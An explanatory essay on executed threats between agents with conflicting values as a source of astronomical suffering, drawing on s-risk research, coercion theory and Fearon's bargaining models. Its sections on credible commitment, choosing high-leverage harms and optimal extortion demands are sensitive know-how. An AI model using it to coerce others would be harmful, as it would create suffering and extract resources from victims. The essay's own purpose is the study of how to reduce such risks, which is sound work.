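# Executed threats between agents with conflicting values as a source of astronomical disvalue

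## Why threats matter to the value of the long-term future

A threat is a commitment to make another agent worse off, by that agent's own values, unless it makes a concession. Kidnappers and governments both make threats. Since the 2010s, a small number of philosophers and researchers have asked what threats might do on a far larger scale. Suppose a future civilisation settles other star systems, and its agents want different things. An agent that cares nothing about suffering could threaten to create vast amounts of it to extract resources from an agent that cares a great deal about it. If agents carry out some of these threats, the suffering could cancel much or all of the good in that future, even though no agent wanted it for its own sake.

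### Longtermism and the value of the future

The question belongs to a debate about longtermism, the claim that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions might affect the very distant future (Tarsney 2020, *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*). DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, splits the view into a moral part and a practical part. The moral part holds that future beings matter and may vastly outnumber those alive today, particularly if people or digital minds spread through space. The practical part holds that present people can predictably improve those future lives. Tarsney considers the objection that nobody can foresee such remote effects well enough for them to outweigh nearer ones. DiGiovanni replies that some events in the near future may lock the world into a very long-lasting condition, so a person would need to foresee only which condition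 that will be. He concedes that it may still be very hard to tell which lasting conditions are dangerous.

The case for preventing extinction depends heavily on the expected value of the future given survival, which is the average value of all the futures that could follow if humanity does not die out, weighted by probability. If that average is large and positive, preventing extinction looks like one of the most important things anyone could do. If it is close to zero or below, the case is much weaker, and improving the quality of the future may matter more than making sure there is one. In the last book he published in his lifetime, Derek Parfit asked whether future happiness will outweigh future misery. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, calls Parfit's discussion brief and inconclusive, though it leans towards yes. Brauner and Grosse-Holz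 give a favourable answer in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, but they grant at the outset that the answer is not obvious. Future people might have terrible lives that they cannot escape, or humane values might have little influence over what powerful agents do to other beings.

Estimates of the long-term future's value have changed considerably. In *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill judged that if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve under 1% of its potential value. He later raised this to nearly 10%, then settled on 5% to 10%, as he and Moorhouse report in *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025). These percentages measure how far the future falls short of the best that people could achieve, and all of them are positive. In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Anthis (2022) estimated whether the future's total value is positive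 or negative. He gave each of a long list of arguments a subjective weight and combined the weights by several methods. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. Anthis advises readers to take all such estimates with "golf balls of salt", which seems right because the sign of his result depends partly on how the weights are combined.

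Much of the optimism in this debate rests on the idea that people often pursue good things for their own sake but seldom pursue bad things that way. They would want happiness, knowledge or the company of friends even if nothing further came of them. Someone who causes suffering is usually after something else, such as cheap meat, and would accept a painless substitute at the same price. Anthis lists a version of this idea as "value through intent", the argument that technology gives people more power to impose their intentions on the universe and that people tend to want good more than bad. If both claims hold, the future should come to look more like what people want, and the suffering that is now a by-product should dwindle as better methods replace the old ones.

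### Alice, Bob and the animals

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a simple case that this reasoning misses. Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice would like some of Bob's resources for purposes that Bob does not value at all. She therefore commits herself, in a way that Bob can believe, to mistreating large numbers of animals unless he hands the resources over. (A commitment here is an arrangement that makes an agent carry out a stated policy even when it would later prefer not to.)

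If Bob complies, the animals are safe, but resources he could have used for things he values go to things he considers worthless. If he refuses, he keeps his resources, but Alice's commitment takes effect and the animals suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that either way, Bob will probably regard the world as worse than it would have been without Alice. If Alice is bluffing, however, Bob can refuse and lose nothing, so much of the theory of threats concerns whether the threatener would carry out the threat.

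Ordinary trade does not leave anyone in Bob's position. In the same essay, Annie cares most about recycling and her trading partner cares most about litter. He agrees to recycle, she agrees to stop littering, and both think the world has improved. Moorhouse and MacAskill place considerable hope in such bargains between groups with different moral views, but they caution that threats could undo the gains. The same difference in values that lets two agents strike a bargain also lets them find something to threaten each other with.

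Alice is the threatener and Bob is the victim. "Victim" always means the agent that receives the threat, even if the beings who would suffer are neither party, like the animals here. An executed threat is one that the victim refused and the threatener then carried out. The execution rate is the share of all threats made that are executed. Extortion means gaining resources by threatening a harm that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to cause, as Alice attempts to do. Disvalue is whatever makes an outcome worse on a given moral view. Suffering is the standard example because almost every moral view counts it as bad, but a threat can target anything that the victim disvalues.

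Neither agent wants animals to suffer. Bob hates the idea, and Alice, who is indifferent to it, would rather not go to the trouble. The suffering may still happen, because Alice can threaten to cause it to get other things she wants from Bob. An observer who considered only what each agent wants for its own sake would wrongly conclude that the animals were safe, and the optimistic thought relies on this kind of reasoning. Bob's compassion is what puts the animals in danger, since Alice would gain nothing by threatening to hurt them if he were as indifferent as she is.

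Threats can do damage even if every victim gives in. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people who hold the correct moral view may be less willing than others to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if no threat is executed. The good things they would have created with those resources would then be lost. An executed threat causes a different kind of loss, because it creates the threatened harm.

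The threatened harm in the story could be of any size. If Alice lived today, she could mistreat the animals on some number of farms. Anthis gives the example of an agent that threatens to torture many simulated copies of another agent unless that agent hands over some of its interstellar resources. Philosophers of mind dispute whether a simulated copy could suffer. If it could, a threatener with the computing power of a spacefaring civilisation might be able to create more suffering than the Earth has ever held.

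### Side effects, malevolence and threats

Very large amounts of suffering could arise in several ways. Suffering can be a side effect, as when a civilisation runs detailed simulations of evolution out of scientific curiosity and the simulated animals feel pain. It can come from malevolence, when a sadistic or vengeful agent gains control of powerful technology. It can also come from threats, when an agent that doesn't want others to suffer creates suffering because a victim refused its demand.

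An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of events "that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". DiGiovanni takes this wording from Althaus and Gloor (2016). "Significant" here means large relative to the suffering we should expect in the future anyway. An older definition required only suffering that vastly exceeds everything on Earth so far, which a large enough civilisation could cause almost by accident, for instance by using 0.01% of its resources to run realistic simulations of nature. The newer definition focuses on futures that are much worse than the typical one. In a paper on superintelligent AI, Sotala and Gloor note that most discussion of disasters from such systems has concerned extinction or a future empty of anything people value, both of which have a value of roughly zero. They argue that a future can also have negative value by the standards of many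 value systems.

An s-risk is agential when agents cause the suffering on purpose. Malevolence can lead to agential s-risks, and so can threats, since Alice would mistreat the animals deliberately even though their suffering doesn't appeal to her. Keeping sadists out of power would do little to prevent threats like hers, because wanting something Bob has is enough of a motive.

### Who developed the idea

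Concern about suffering on an astronomical scale predates the work on threats. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, estimated a probability of about 70% that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it reduced, leaving out happiness and the effects of any compromise between people with different values. The scenarios behind the estimate include settlers spreading wild animals to other planets, simulations containing sentient creatures, computer processes that suffer while doing useful work, and possibilities nobody has yet thought of, but not threats. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, considered agents with differing values who compete for power, and suggested that they may all expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. Alice and Bob are in a similar situation, but Alice bargains more aggressively.

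Threats became a subject of their own in the second half of the 2010s, largely through people connected with the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on reducing s-risks from advanced AI. The Center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a short history of one proposal, begins with unpublished work that Caspar Oesterheld did there in 2016. He proposed that an agent might adopt an added aversion to something harmless, so that threats would target that instead of what the agent really cares about. Tobias Baumann named the idea and published it in a blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which the history dates to 2017 and the Center's blog carried in February 2018. Baumann calls threats "an important form of agential s-risks" and names two settings for them, attempted extortion and escalating conflict. He also admits that a good understanding of threats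 among many agents, as opposed to two, is "sorely elusive".

Jesse Clifton's December 2019 research agenda made threats central to the Center's work. Clifton proposed that strategic threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AI systems or by people assisted by AI, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. He cited the Cold War as a precedent for the danger that threats can pose to a whole civilisation. Much of the agenda consists of open questions, such as what would make one AI system's commitments believable to another, and whether agents can bargain without ending in destructive conflict.

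Anthis then included threats in the wider debate about whether the future will be good. His 2022 essay lists them as one of six arguments that the future's expected value is negative, alongside the historical record of human cruelty and the tendency of evolution to produce suffering. He gives threats only a few lines, half of them counterarguments. By 2025, Moorhouse and MacAskill had also taken up the idea, in an essay that does not start from a special concern with suffering. They conclude that executed threats could remove most of the value of a future built on trade between moral views, or even make it worse than extinction.

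The agreement among these writers is weaker evidence than it may look, because they did not work independently. Baumann credits Oesterheld and thanks Tomasik for comments. Anthis thanks Baumann and DiGiovanni. Moorhouse and MacAskill refer readers to Clifton and Baumann for the existing discussion. According to the Center's history, though, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky independently proposed something similar to surrogate goals in an article on keeping AI systems well away from the worst outcomes.

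### Why so little is public

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe public writing on threats as "very limited". They say this is because learning about the topic can sometimes make threats more likely, so people who study it are reluctant to share their research widely. For example, a would-be threatener could use a good account of what makes threats succeed.

The forum post *ASI Already Knows About Torture* disputes that reasoning, arguing that the basic idea of threatening what someone loves is too obvious to be worth hiding. Religions have threatened people with eternal torment for millennia, drug cartels threaten their enemies' families, and a superintelligent system would have read about all of it. The post adds that secrecy keeps out people who might help solve the problem. One reader replied that there are plausible counterarguments and recommended roughly the present level of caution.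 The reader also objected to how the case had been made public, since a risky idea is much easier to hold back than to withdraw later. The post is persuasive about the basic idea, but less so about detailed work on how to make such threats credible or profitable, where publication could plausibly add something new.

The caution makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much is known, because a thin public record could mean that few people have worked on the problem or that researchers have kept their results private. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that they have not investigated the issue in much depth, despite its importance. They therefore work out what follows for different moral views if executed threats use up a small but meaningful fraction of future resources, without estimating how large that fraction is likely to be.

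## How a coercive threat works and why it targets what the victim disvalues

Alice's threat against Bob involves up to three decisions. She decides whether to make the threat, he decides whether to concede, and if he refuses, she decides whether to carry it out. To see what they would do, suppose Alice demands something worth 10 to each of them. She would count mistreating the animals as a loss of 1, and Bob would count it as a loss of 50.

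| Outcome | Alice (threatener) | Bob (victim) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| Alice threatens and Bob concedes | +10 | −10 |
| Bob refuses and Alice carries out the threat | −1 | −50 |
| Bob refuses and Alice backs down | 0 | 0 |

Game theorists usually solve such a game by backward induction, starting with the last decision and working back to the first. Alice makes the last decision, after Bob has refused. Since the threat has already failed, mistreating the animals would lose her 1 and gain her nothing, so she does better by backing down. Bob can foresee this, so he expects to lose nothing by refusing and 10 by conceding, and he refuses. Alice can foresee his refusal, so she has nothing to gain by threatening him. Without some form of commitment, the threat is empty, and it would be even if the harm were 50 million instead of 50.

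Now suppose Alice first builds a machine that she cannot switch off and that will automatically mistreat the animals unless Bob pays. If Bob understands the machine, he compares a loss of 10 with a loss of 50, and he pays. Alice gains 10 because she gave up the option of backing down.

Machines like that are rare, but there are substitutes. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a reprint of a 1959 lecture, analysed a similar game and observed that threats are usually implausible because carrying them out leaves the threatener worse off. He listed four remedies. A threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what a rational person would do, or appear irrational (or, like Hitler, be irrational). In the example, suppose Alice deposits 2 with a third party and loses it if she backs down. After a refusal, she gets −1 if she carries out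 the threat and −2 if she backs down, so she does better by carrying it out.

Governments have used similar devices. During the Cold War, many people doubted that the United States would risk nuclear war over Western Europe. The lecture notes *Credible commitments* explain how stationing American soldiers there made the threat more believable. A Soviet invasion would have had to kill them, and an American government could hardly have ignored tens of thousands of dead citizens even if it cared little about Europe.

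The threat can work even if Bob isn't certain that Alice would carry it out. If he thinks she would do so with probability *p*, his expected loss from refusing is 50*p*, which is more than 10 whenever *p* is above one in five. The larger the harm, the less convincing Alice needs to be. With a harm of 500, a chance of just over one in fifty would be enough.

In this simple version, nobody carries out a committed threat, because a victim who understands it always gives in. Threats are carried out when the situation differs from this version, for instance when Bob wrongly believes Alice is bluffing.

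### Leverage

Leverage is the victim's loss from the threatened harm divided by the threatener's loss from causing it, with both measured in a common unit, such as resources. Alice's leverage over Bob is 50 because Bob would give up 50 units of resources to prevent the harm, and Alice would use up one unit in causing it. Backward induction doesn't require a common unit, because each agent compares only its own outcomes.

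In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann gives an example in which Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. Her leverage, the ratio of Bob's loss to hers if she presses it, is 20. Baumann suggests, as a rule of thumb, that extortion works well only if three conditions hold. First, the threatener must have much more to gain than to lose, as Alice does if she stands to gain $1,000 and lose $500. Second, the victim must have little to gain by refusing compared with what he risks. If Bob refuses instead of paying, he saves $1,000 if Alice is bluffing and loses another $9,000 if she isn't. Third, leverage must be high, so that carrying out the threat hurts the victim much more than the threatener.

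Both parts of the ratio matter to a threatener. Bob's loss limits how much Alice can demand, because he will give up at most 50, even if he is sure the threat is real. Alice's own loss from carrying out the threat determines how many victims can refuse before making threats stops benefiting her. If she makes the same committed threat to many victims and demands 10 from each, she gains overall as long as more than one in eleven concede. If she lost 5 instead of 1 each time she caused the harm, more than one in three would have to concede.

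A committed threat can succeed even with leverage below 1. If Alice lost 60 by mistreating the animals, Bob would still rather lose 10 by giving in than 50 by refusing. But Alice would lose 60 each time he refused, so a sensible threatener looks for a threat she would lose less by carrying out. High leverage doesn't guarantee success either, since Bob won't give up 10 to avoid losing 2, even if Alice would lose almost nothing by carrying out the threat.

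Alice therefore looks for something that is easy for her to cause and very bad by Bob's standards. Suppose that if she damaged his house, she would lose 5 units of value, because he has locks and an alarm, and he would lose 20. Her leverage, the ratio of his loss to hers, would be only 4. Mistreating animals gives her a leverage of 50, so she threatens to do that. Her own tastes matter only because they affect how much she loses. If she were slightly fond of animals, she would lose more by hurting them and might choose a different threat. Unlike a sadist, who would choose a harm that appealed to him, Alice chooses the harm that is worst for Bob per unit of her own loss. If Bob cared even more about coral reefs, and they were as easy to destroy, she would threaten those.

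Victims can reduce a threatener's leverage by being able to retaliate. Baumann gives Bob a button too, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to press it once Alice has pressed hers, carrying out the threat costs her $2,500 and him $11,000 (the example lets him go into debt). Alice's leverage falls from 20 to 4.4, but Bob would also lose more than before if she carried out the threat.

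### Causing harm and withholding good

Alice has other ways to make the world worse for Bob. If he loved old forests, she could threaten to cut one down, or threaten not to plant one even though planting it would cost her almost nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill find such threats less worrying because they think a threatener can generally get more leverage, for the same personal sacrifice, by causing a specific harm than by destroying or withholding a comparable amount of good.

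Moorhouse and MacAskill offer this as an impression, without much argument, but there are reasons to think it is often true. Alice can withhold from Bob only what she would otherwise have given him, which may be nothing. She can destroy only goods that already exist, and Bob can guard them. But she can cause suffering on her own property, as much as her resources allow. Moorhouse and MacAskill also observe that on many views bads weigh more heavily than goods, and that some bads may take far fewer resources to create than any good that would make up for them.

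The claim is weaker for destruction than for withholding, because destroying things often takes very little effort. A single match can burn down a forest that took centuries to grow. Someone who cares most about irreplaceable things, such as a species or a holy site, may have more to fear from threats to destroy them than from threats to create something bad.

### Who is exposed

Most people care intensely about themselves and their families. That gives a threatener plenty of leverage, but only if she can reach these few, often well-protected people. Bob cares about suffering wherever it happens, so Alice can cause it in a place he will never visit, perhaps a star system she controls. She could also create new victims by breeding animals or, if simulated minds can suffer, by running simulations. Bob cannot protect these victims in advance because they don't exist yet.

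Bob is more vulnerable to threats if he cares about quantity. Suppose his values are linear, so that each added unit of resources counts equally, for better or worse. If one unit of Alice's resources can cause him a loss of 50, ten units can cause a loss of 500. If he instead thought that tormenting a thousand animals was no worse than tormenting one, Alice would have no reason to threaten to torment more than one. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that values on a cosmic scale are very unusual today, and that the people who hold them are unusually likely to be altruistic. They add that such values could become more common if people grow vastly richer or reflect with the help of superintelligent advisers.

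Distant suffering is easy to cause, but threatening it gives no leverage over a victim who doesn't care about it, so there is little reason to make such threats against most people now alive. A politician who heard that a trillion simulated minds would suffer unless she changed a law would probably ignore the threat, and an agent ruthless enough to make it could threaten her children or her career instead. There is more reason to threaten agents who do care about distant suffering and who control a lot of resources. Such threats may also become more attractive over time if future agents get very good at defending their bodies and property, because undefended targets would then be easier to threaten by comparison.

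Baumann notes that a threatener may hold back if powerful third parties share the victim's concern, since they might retaliate, or if carrying out the threat would damage something the threatener values. The most tempting victim would then be a wealthy agent whose values few others share. Persuading more people to care about suffering would give Bob allies, but it would also make suffering a more likely target, and Baumann isn't sure which effect is larger. Alice also has to find out what Bob minds most, so she could not use his compassion against him if he could convincingly hide it.

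The payoff table includes Alice and Bob but not the animals, whose suffering affects the bargain only to the extent that Bob cares about it. Suppose an impartial observer would put the harm at 1,000, while Bob puts it at 50. If Alice demands 60, Bob does better by his own standards to refuse, even though the animals would be far better off if he complied.

Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss a related difficulty for moral progress. Many oppressed groups won better treatment partly by protesting and organising, but chickens cannot do that, and people slaughter some 200 million of them a day. Future people could design digital minds that never complain about their treatment. Beings created only as the object of a threat would be in an even weaker position, because they would not exist when the parties made their decisions.

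### Threats, offers and hard bargains

Once Alice has committed to her threat, she and Bob resemble a seller and a buyer. Bob would pay up to 50 to avoid the harm, and Alice would take any payment rather than spend 1 on causing it. Any price between 0 and 50 leaves both better off than if she carries out the threat. Extortion therefore has the same payoff structure as bargaining over the gains from trade, as Baumann points out, although almost everyone thinks that robbing people is different from selling them things.

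One difference between a trade and a threat is where the parties end up if they fail to agree. When a house sale falls through, the seller still has the house and the buyer still has the money. But when Bob refuses Alice, he ends up 50 worse off than if he had never met her. Honest traders use pressure too. The forum post *The game theory of blackmail* argues that every trade contains a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Either trader can threaten to call off a deal that would benefit both unless the other accepts worse terms. Normally, people lose only the gains they were hoping for when a deal is cancelled. But for a starving person, losing a deal for food could be worse than a beating.

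To threaten someone is to propose making them worse off than a baseline, which is how things would have gone without the proposal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that a robber and a drug company might both propose "Your money or your life". Both say that something bad will follow unless the listener pays, so we need the baseline to tell the two proposals apart. In a 1969 essay that shaped most later work on coercion, Robert Nozick took the baseline to be the normal or expected course of events. The robber is making a threat because people who keep their wallets do not normally get shot. A travel agent who refuses to give away holidays is only making an offer, since people don't normally receive holidays without paying for them.

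"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In *Coercion*, Kiener calls these the statistical and the moral baseline, and illustrates the difference with a case from Nozick. A slave owner beats a slave every morning for no reason. One day he says he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, and most people would agree that the slave acts under coercion. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and the slave prefers the one without beatings.

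Each attempt to improve on this has its own problems. Michael Gorr proposed letting the recipient's preferences settle every case, but customers would prefer free electricity, and the power company doesn't seem to coerce them by disconnecting those who don't pay. Alan Wertheimer asked whether the proposal would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, and often treated this as a question about the recipient's rights. Harry Frankfurt objected that the ordinary course of events is an unstable standard. In an example from an ethics course handout, *Coercion* (2026), a merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than before but is only making them a worse offer. Frankfurt preferred a "subtraction baseline", which takes away what the proposer contributes. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly compare Bob's world with one without Alice.

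Threats against third parties make the problem harder. Mistreating animals may violate the animals' rights, but it is unclear that it violates any of Bob's, so under a test based on the recipient's rights, Alice might not be threatening him at all. Mitchell Berman's account, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fits better. It counts a coercive threat as wrongful if carrying it out would be immoral, whoever would suffer. But agents with conflicting values, such as Alice and Bob, disagree about what is immoral, so they can also dispute the moral baseline. This is one reason laws against such threats are difficult to write.

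A baseline that ignores morality can still distinguish some trades from extortion. Baumann considers a "default option", which he tentatively describes as what an agent would have done if it were just maximising its own utility. In a trade, both agents change what they do and end up better off than under the default. In extortion, one agent threatens to leave the other worse off than under the default unless the other gives it something.

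Suppose Alice already runs a cruel but profitable farm and offers to close it for a fee. Her default is to keep farming, so by Baumann's definition she is proposing a trade. If she would not otherwise have farmed and opens the farm only to pressure Bob, she is extorting him. Gorr would disagree about the existing farm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he accepted that if Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's television watching, and Smith offers to change his habits for a fee, Smith is coercing Jones.

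Many real cases would fall in between. Alice might expand a profitable farm well past its most profitable size because she expects Bob to pay her to close it. In one sense she is just maximising her own utility, so Baumann's default does not clearly classify the expansion as extortion. But if Bob did not care about animals, she would still run the original farm and would have no reason to build the extension, so the extension is extortion.

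### What surrounds the bargain

Baumann thinks that extortion and trade differ most clearly in their wider effects. Making a good deal encourages others to trade, while giving in to a threat encourages others to threaten. If giving in to Alice would attract five more threateners who each extract another 10, Bob loses 60 by conceding, and he should refuse even if he believes she will carry out her threat. The effects on the threatener are less certain. Carrying out a threat can earn a mafia member respect and make his next threat more believable, but it also drives away people who might have traded with him. Baumann expects the damage to outweigh the benefit in most cases, but he isn't very confident.

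Someone who expects to trade has reason to make future deals easier, whereas someone who expects threats has reason to start limiting the damage long before anyone makes one. For example, they might hold wealth as knowledge instead of money, because an extortionist may not be able to use the knowledge.

Retaliation harms both sides, as carrying out an extortionate threat usually does, but it responds to another agent's harmful or uncooperative act. Baumann suggests that people accept proportionate retaliation and condemn extortion mainly for practical reasons: the possibility of retaliation helps keep most agents cooperative, while the possibility of extortion leaves most of them worse off. This explains some cases that definitions based on a default get wrong. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency threatens a pure egoist with something worse than his default, so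 those definitions count it as extortion. Most people still have reason to support the law, because they may need rescuing themselves.

Extortion also depends on what each side can predict about the other. Baumann considers two agents who can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee that the victim will never give in and so make no threat, or the victim might verify that the threatener is committed to carrying out the harm and so give in. Baumann finds both outcomes equally plausible at first sight and knows of no clear solution even in this special case.

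## Why rational agents would carry out threats

Carrying out a threat is wasteful, because some payment from Bob would have left both him and Alice better off. Two rational agents who foresaw this would agree on a payment instead. It matters whether rational agents would ever carry out threats, because if only foolish ones did, we could expect the problem to fade as agents became wiser.

Rational agents would carry out threats partly because they had committed themselves to doing so. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". If Alice and Bob can settle on any price between 0 and 50, and each prefers a poor deal to none, the one who cannot give way gets the better price. But an agent who cannot give way also cannot correct a mistake. If Alice's machine cannot be switched off, it will hurt the animals even after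 she learns that she misjudged Bob.

Commitment explains why a threatener follows through after a refusal, but not why a rational victim would refuse a committed threatener's demand, or why a rational threatener would demand so much that the victim refuses.

### Why the two sides fail to reach a deal

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked a similar question about states. In his example, two parties can split $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose state A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost A and its opponent *a* and *b* respectively, measured as shares of what they are fighting over. Unless the states enjoy gambling, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and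 *p* + *b*. Such deals always exist because war always costs something.

An explanation therefore has to show what keeps states from finding one of these deals. Pointing to their conflicting interests or the absence of a world government is not enough. Fearon found two explanations convincing: states may have private information that they have a motive to misrepresent, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. He found a third explanation, that the stakes cannot be divided, less compelling.

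The private information might be how much a state minds fighting. A rival who doesn't know this has to guess how much to demand. A larger demand brings in more if the other side accepts it, but is more likely to start a war. Asking the state doesn't help, because every state would give whichever answer led to the smallest demand. Fearon proved that in his model, if making a statement doesn't itself help or hurt either side and the rival doesn't choose its demands at random, the rival makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war is the same as it would be without talk.

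He illustrates this with July 1914. On 21 July, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The statement had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state, Jagow, had predicted three days earlier that there would be "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

Bob has the opposite motive from the Russians, because he wants to look as though he hardly cares about the animals. If Alice believed that, she would demand less or leave him alone. But he would say he didn't care even if he cared deeply, so Alice learns nothing from his words. To convince her, he would have to do something a more compassionate person could not bear, such as refusing to give in to a smaller threat and letting her carry it out. Fearon makes a similar point about states, which may have to run a real risk of war to show that they are willing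 to fight.

Bob can be uncertain about Alice too. Her machine may be real, but bluffers also claim to have machines. If he thinks too few such claims are true, he will refuse, and if hers is true, the animals will suffer.

### A model of private information

A simple model illustrates how often a rational threatener might have to carry out its threats, but it does not estimate how often threateners actually do.

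Suppose Alice makes Bob a single demand, *d*, which she cannot change later. She has bound herself to carry out her threat if he refuses, and he knows it. If she carries it out, Bob loses some amount between 0 and *H*, and Alice loses *c*, which is less than *H*. Bob knows how much he would lose, but Alice knows only that every amount in that range is equally likely. Bob concedes if his loss would be at least *d*.

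The chance that the harm would cost him less than *d*, so that he refuses, is *d*/*H*. Alice's average gain from making the threat is therefore

*d*(1 − *d*/*H*) − *c*(*d*/*H*).

The first term is the payment multiplied by the chance of getting it. The second is the cost of following through multiplied by the chance that she has to. A higher demand increases the payment but leads more victims to refuse. To find the best demand, we differentiate with respect to *d*, which gives 1 − 2*d*/*H* − *c*/*H*, and set the result to zero:

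*d* = (*H* − *c*)/2.

Dividing by *H* gives the execution rate:

*d*/*H* = (1 − *c*/*H*)/2.

If *H* is 100 and *c* is 10, Alice demands 45, and 45% of victims refuse. She collects 45 from the others and loses 10 on each refusal, for an average gain of 20.25. By demanding only 5, she could reduce refusals to 5%, but her average gain would fall to 4.25. She therefore makes the higher demand, even though she expects nearly half of her threats to fail.

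| What Alice knows about Bob's loss | Her cost of following through | Her best demand | Execution rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 100 | 10 | 45 | 45% |
| Between 0 and 100 | 50 | 25 | 25% |
| Between 20 and 100 | 10 | 45 | 31% |
| Between 80 and 100 | 10 | 80 | 0% |

In the last row, every victim will pay 80. If Alice asked for 81, she would gain 1 more from most of them but lose the whole payment from one in twenty. She is therefore better off asking for 80, and she carries out no threats. With a cost of 10, the same thing happens whenever she is sure that Bob would lose at least 45. A threatener can therefore be somewhat unsure how much her victims would lose and still never have to carry out a threat.

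Threats fail more often when Alice would lose less by carrying them out, because she has less to fear from a refusal and so demands more. As her loss approaches zero, the execution rate approaches one half. Increasing the threatened harm doesn't change the rate if her own loss grows in proportion. The ceiling of one half comes from assuming that every possible loss to the target is equally likely, and other assumptions would give other ceilings. This is a special case of a model of conflict between states that Fearon solved. He found that for a broad range of assumptions about what the other side would lose, there is always some risk of conflict if the side making the demand would itself lose little enough.

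The victims who refuse are the ones who mind the threatened harm least. With *H* at 100 and *c* at 10, 45% of victims refuse, and they would lose 22.5 on average, compared with 50 for all victims. Measured by how much the victims mind, only about a fifth of the threatened harm happens. But the animals suffer just as much if Bob cares little about them, so if every threat involves the same number of animals, 45% of the threatened suffering takes place.

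Alice also carries out threats when both sides would have preferred a smaller payment. For example, a victim who would lose 30 from the harm refuses to pay 45, although a payment of 20 would have left both better off than the executed threat does. Alice cannot lower her demand after a refusal, because if victims expected her to, they would all refuse the first demand.

### Commitment problems, indivisible stakes, reputation and error

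Agents who know everything about each other can still fail to reach a deal if they can't trust each other to keep it. Suppose Bob would pay 10 to save the animals, but nothing stops Alice from repeating the threat after he pays. If he expects her to repeat it often enough, he does better to refuse once and be rid of her. The same would be true if conceding attracted other threateners. Both would prefer a single payment of 10, but Bob would need to be able to rely on Alice's promise to stop. She may be unable to bind herself to that promise even if she can bind herself to hurting the animals.

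Fearon suggests that something similar may have contributed to the Winter War of 1939. The Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared he might use the islands to press for more. Both sides had clearly wished to avoid the costly war that followed.

A change in relative strength creates the same problem. A state that is growing weaker may attack a rising rival because it fears the terms it will have to accept later, and the rival cannot commit to keeping its demands modest once it is strong. Bob has a similar reason to resist Alice early if he expects her demands to grow.

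Deals can also fail because the stakes are hard to divide. Suppose Alice demands a holy site that Bob values at 60, and he would pay up to 50 in cash to avoid the harm she threatens. He would then pay her, but he would not give up the site. Fearon doubts that many disputes are like this, since the parties can usually add money or concessions on other issues. Princes used to buy and sell land, and mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by holding lotteries for construction contracts. But a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne helped to start the Franco-Prussian War. The two candidates could in principle have taken turns, but presumably nobody proposed this, and it would have violated too many conventions to work. Money may also fail to satisfy Alice if she cares about the site for religious reasons.

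A threatener with no machine may follow through to protect her reputation. Suppose Alice expects to threaten ten more people, and each will pay her 10 only if she punishes Bob. Spending 1 to hurt the animals then protects an income of 100. Bob may refuse for a similar reason, to show later threateners that he doesn't pay. Fearon notes that some people explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way, and that small nations sometimes fight losing wars to show they are hard to subdue.

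Finally, people make mistakes. Alice may overestimate Bob's compassion, Bob may fail to understand her machine, or the machine may go off after he has paid. Fearon distinguishes errors like these from disagreements that come from private information. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Much of this gap came from things only the Japanese knew about their forces, and revealing their plans would have spoiled them. But people with the same information can also reach different conclusions because war is too complicated to analyse well. Fearon suspects that such limits on reasoning may matter more than military secrets. If secrets were the main cause, leaders would often treat an opponent's firmness as a sign of hidden military strength, and he knew of no clear case of this.

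We cannot predict from any of these causes which threats will end badly. Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining an individual war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Similarly, Alice can predict that 45% of her victims will refuse, but if she could tell which ones, she would change her demands.

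### Would more capable agents avoid this?

Some of these problems look like human limitations, so we might hope that more capable agents would solve them. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton considers whether this holds for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems about as capable as people, or more capable, at most kinds of work. Such a system might let rivals inspect a copy of it to check its goals and commitments. Two such systems might also enforce a treaty by building a successor whose goal is to carry it out.

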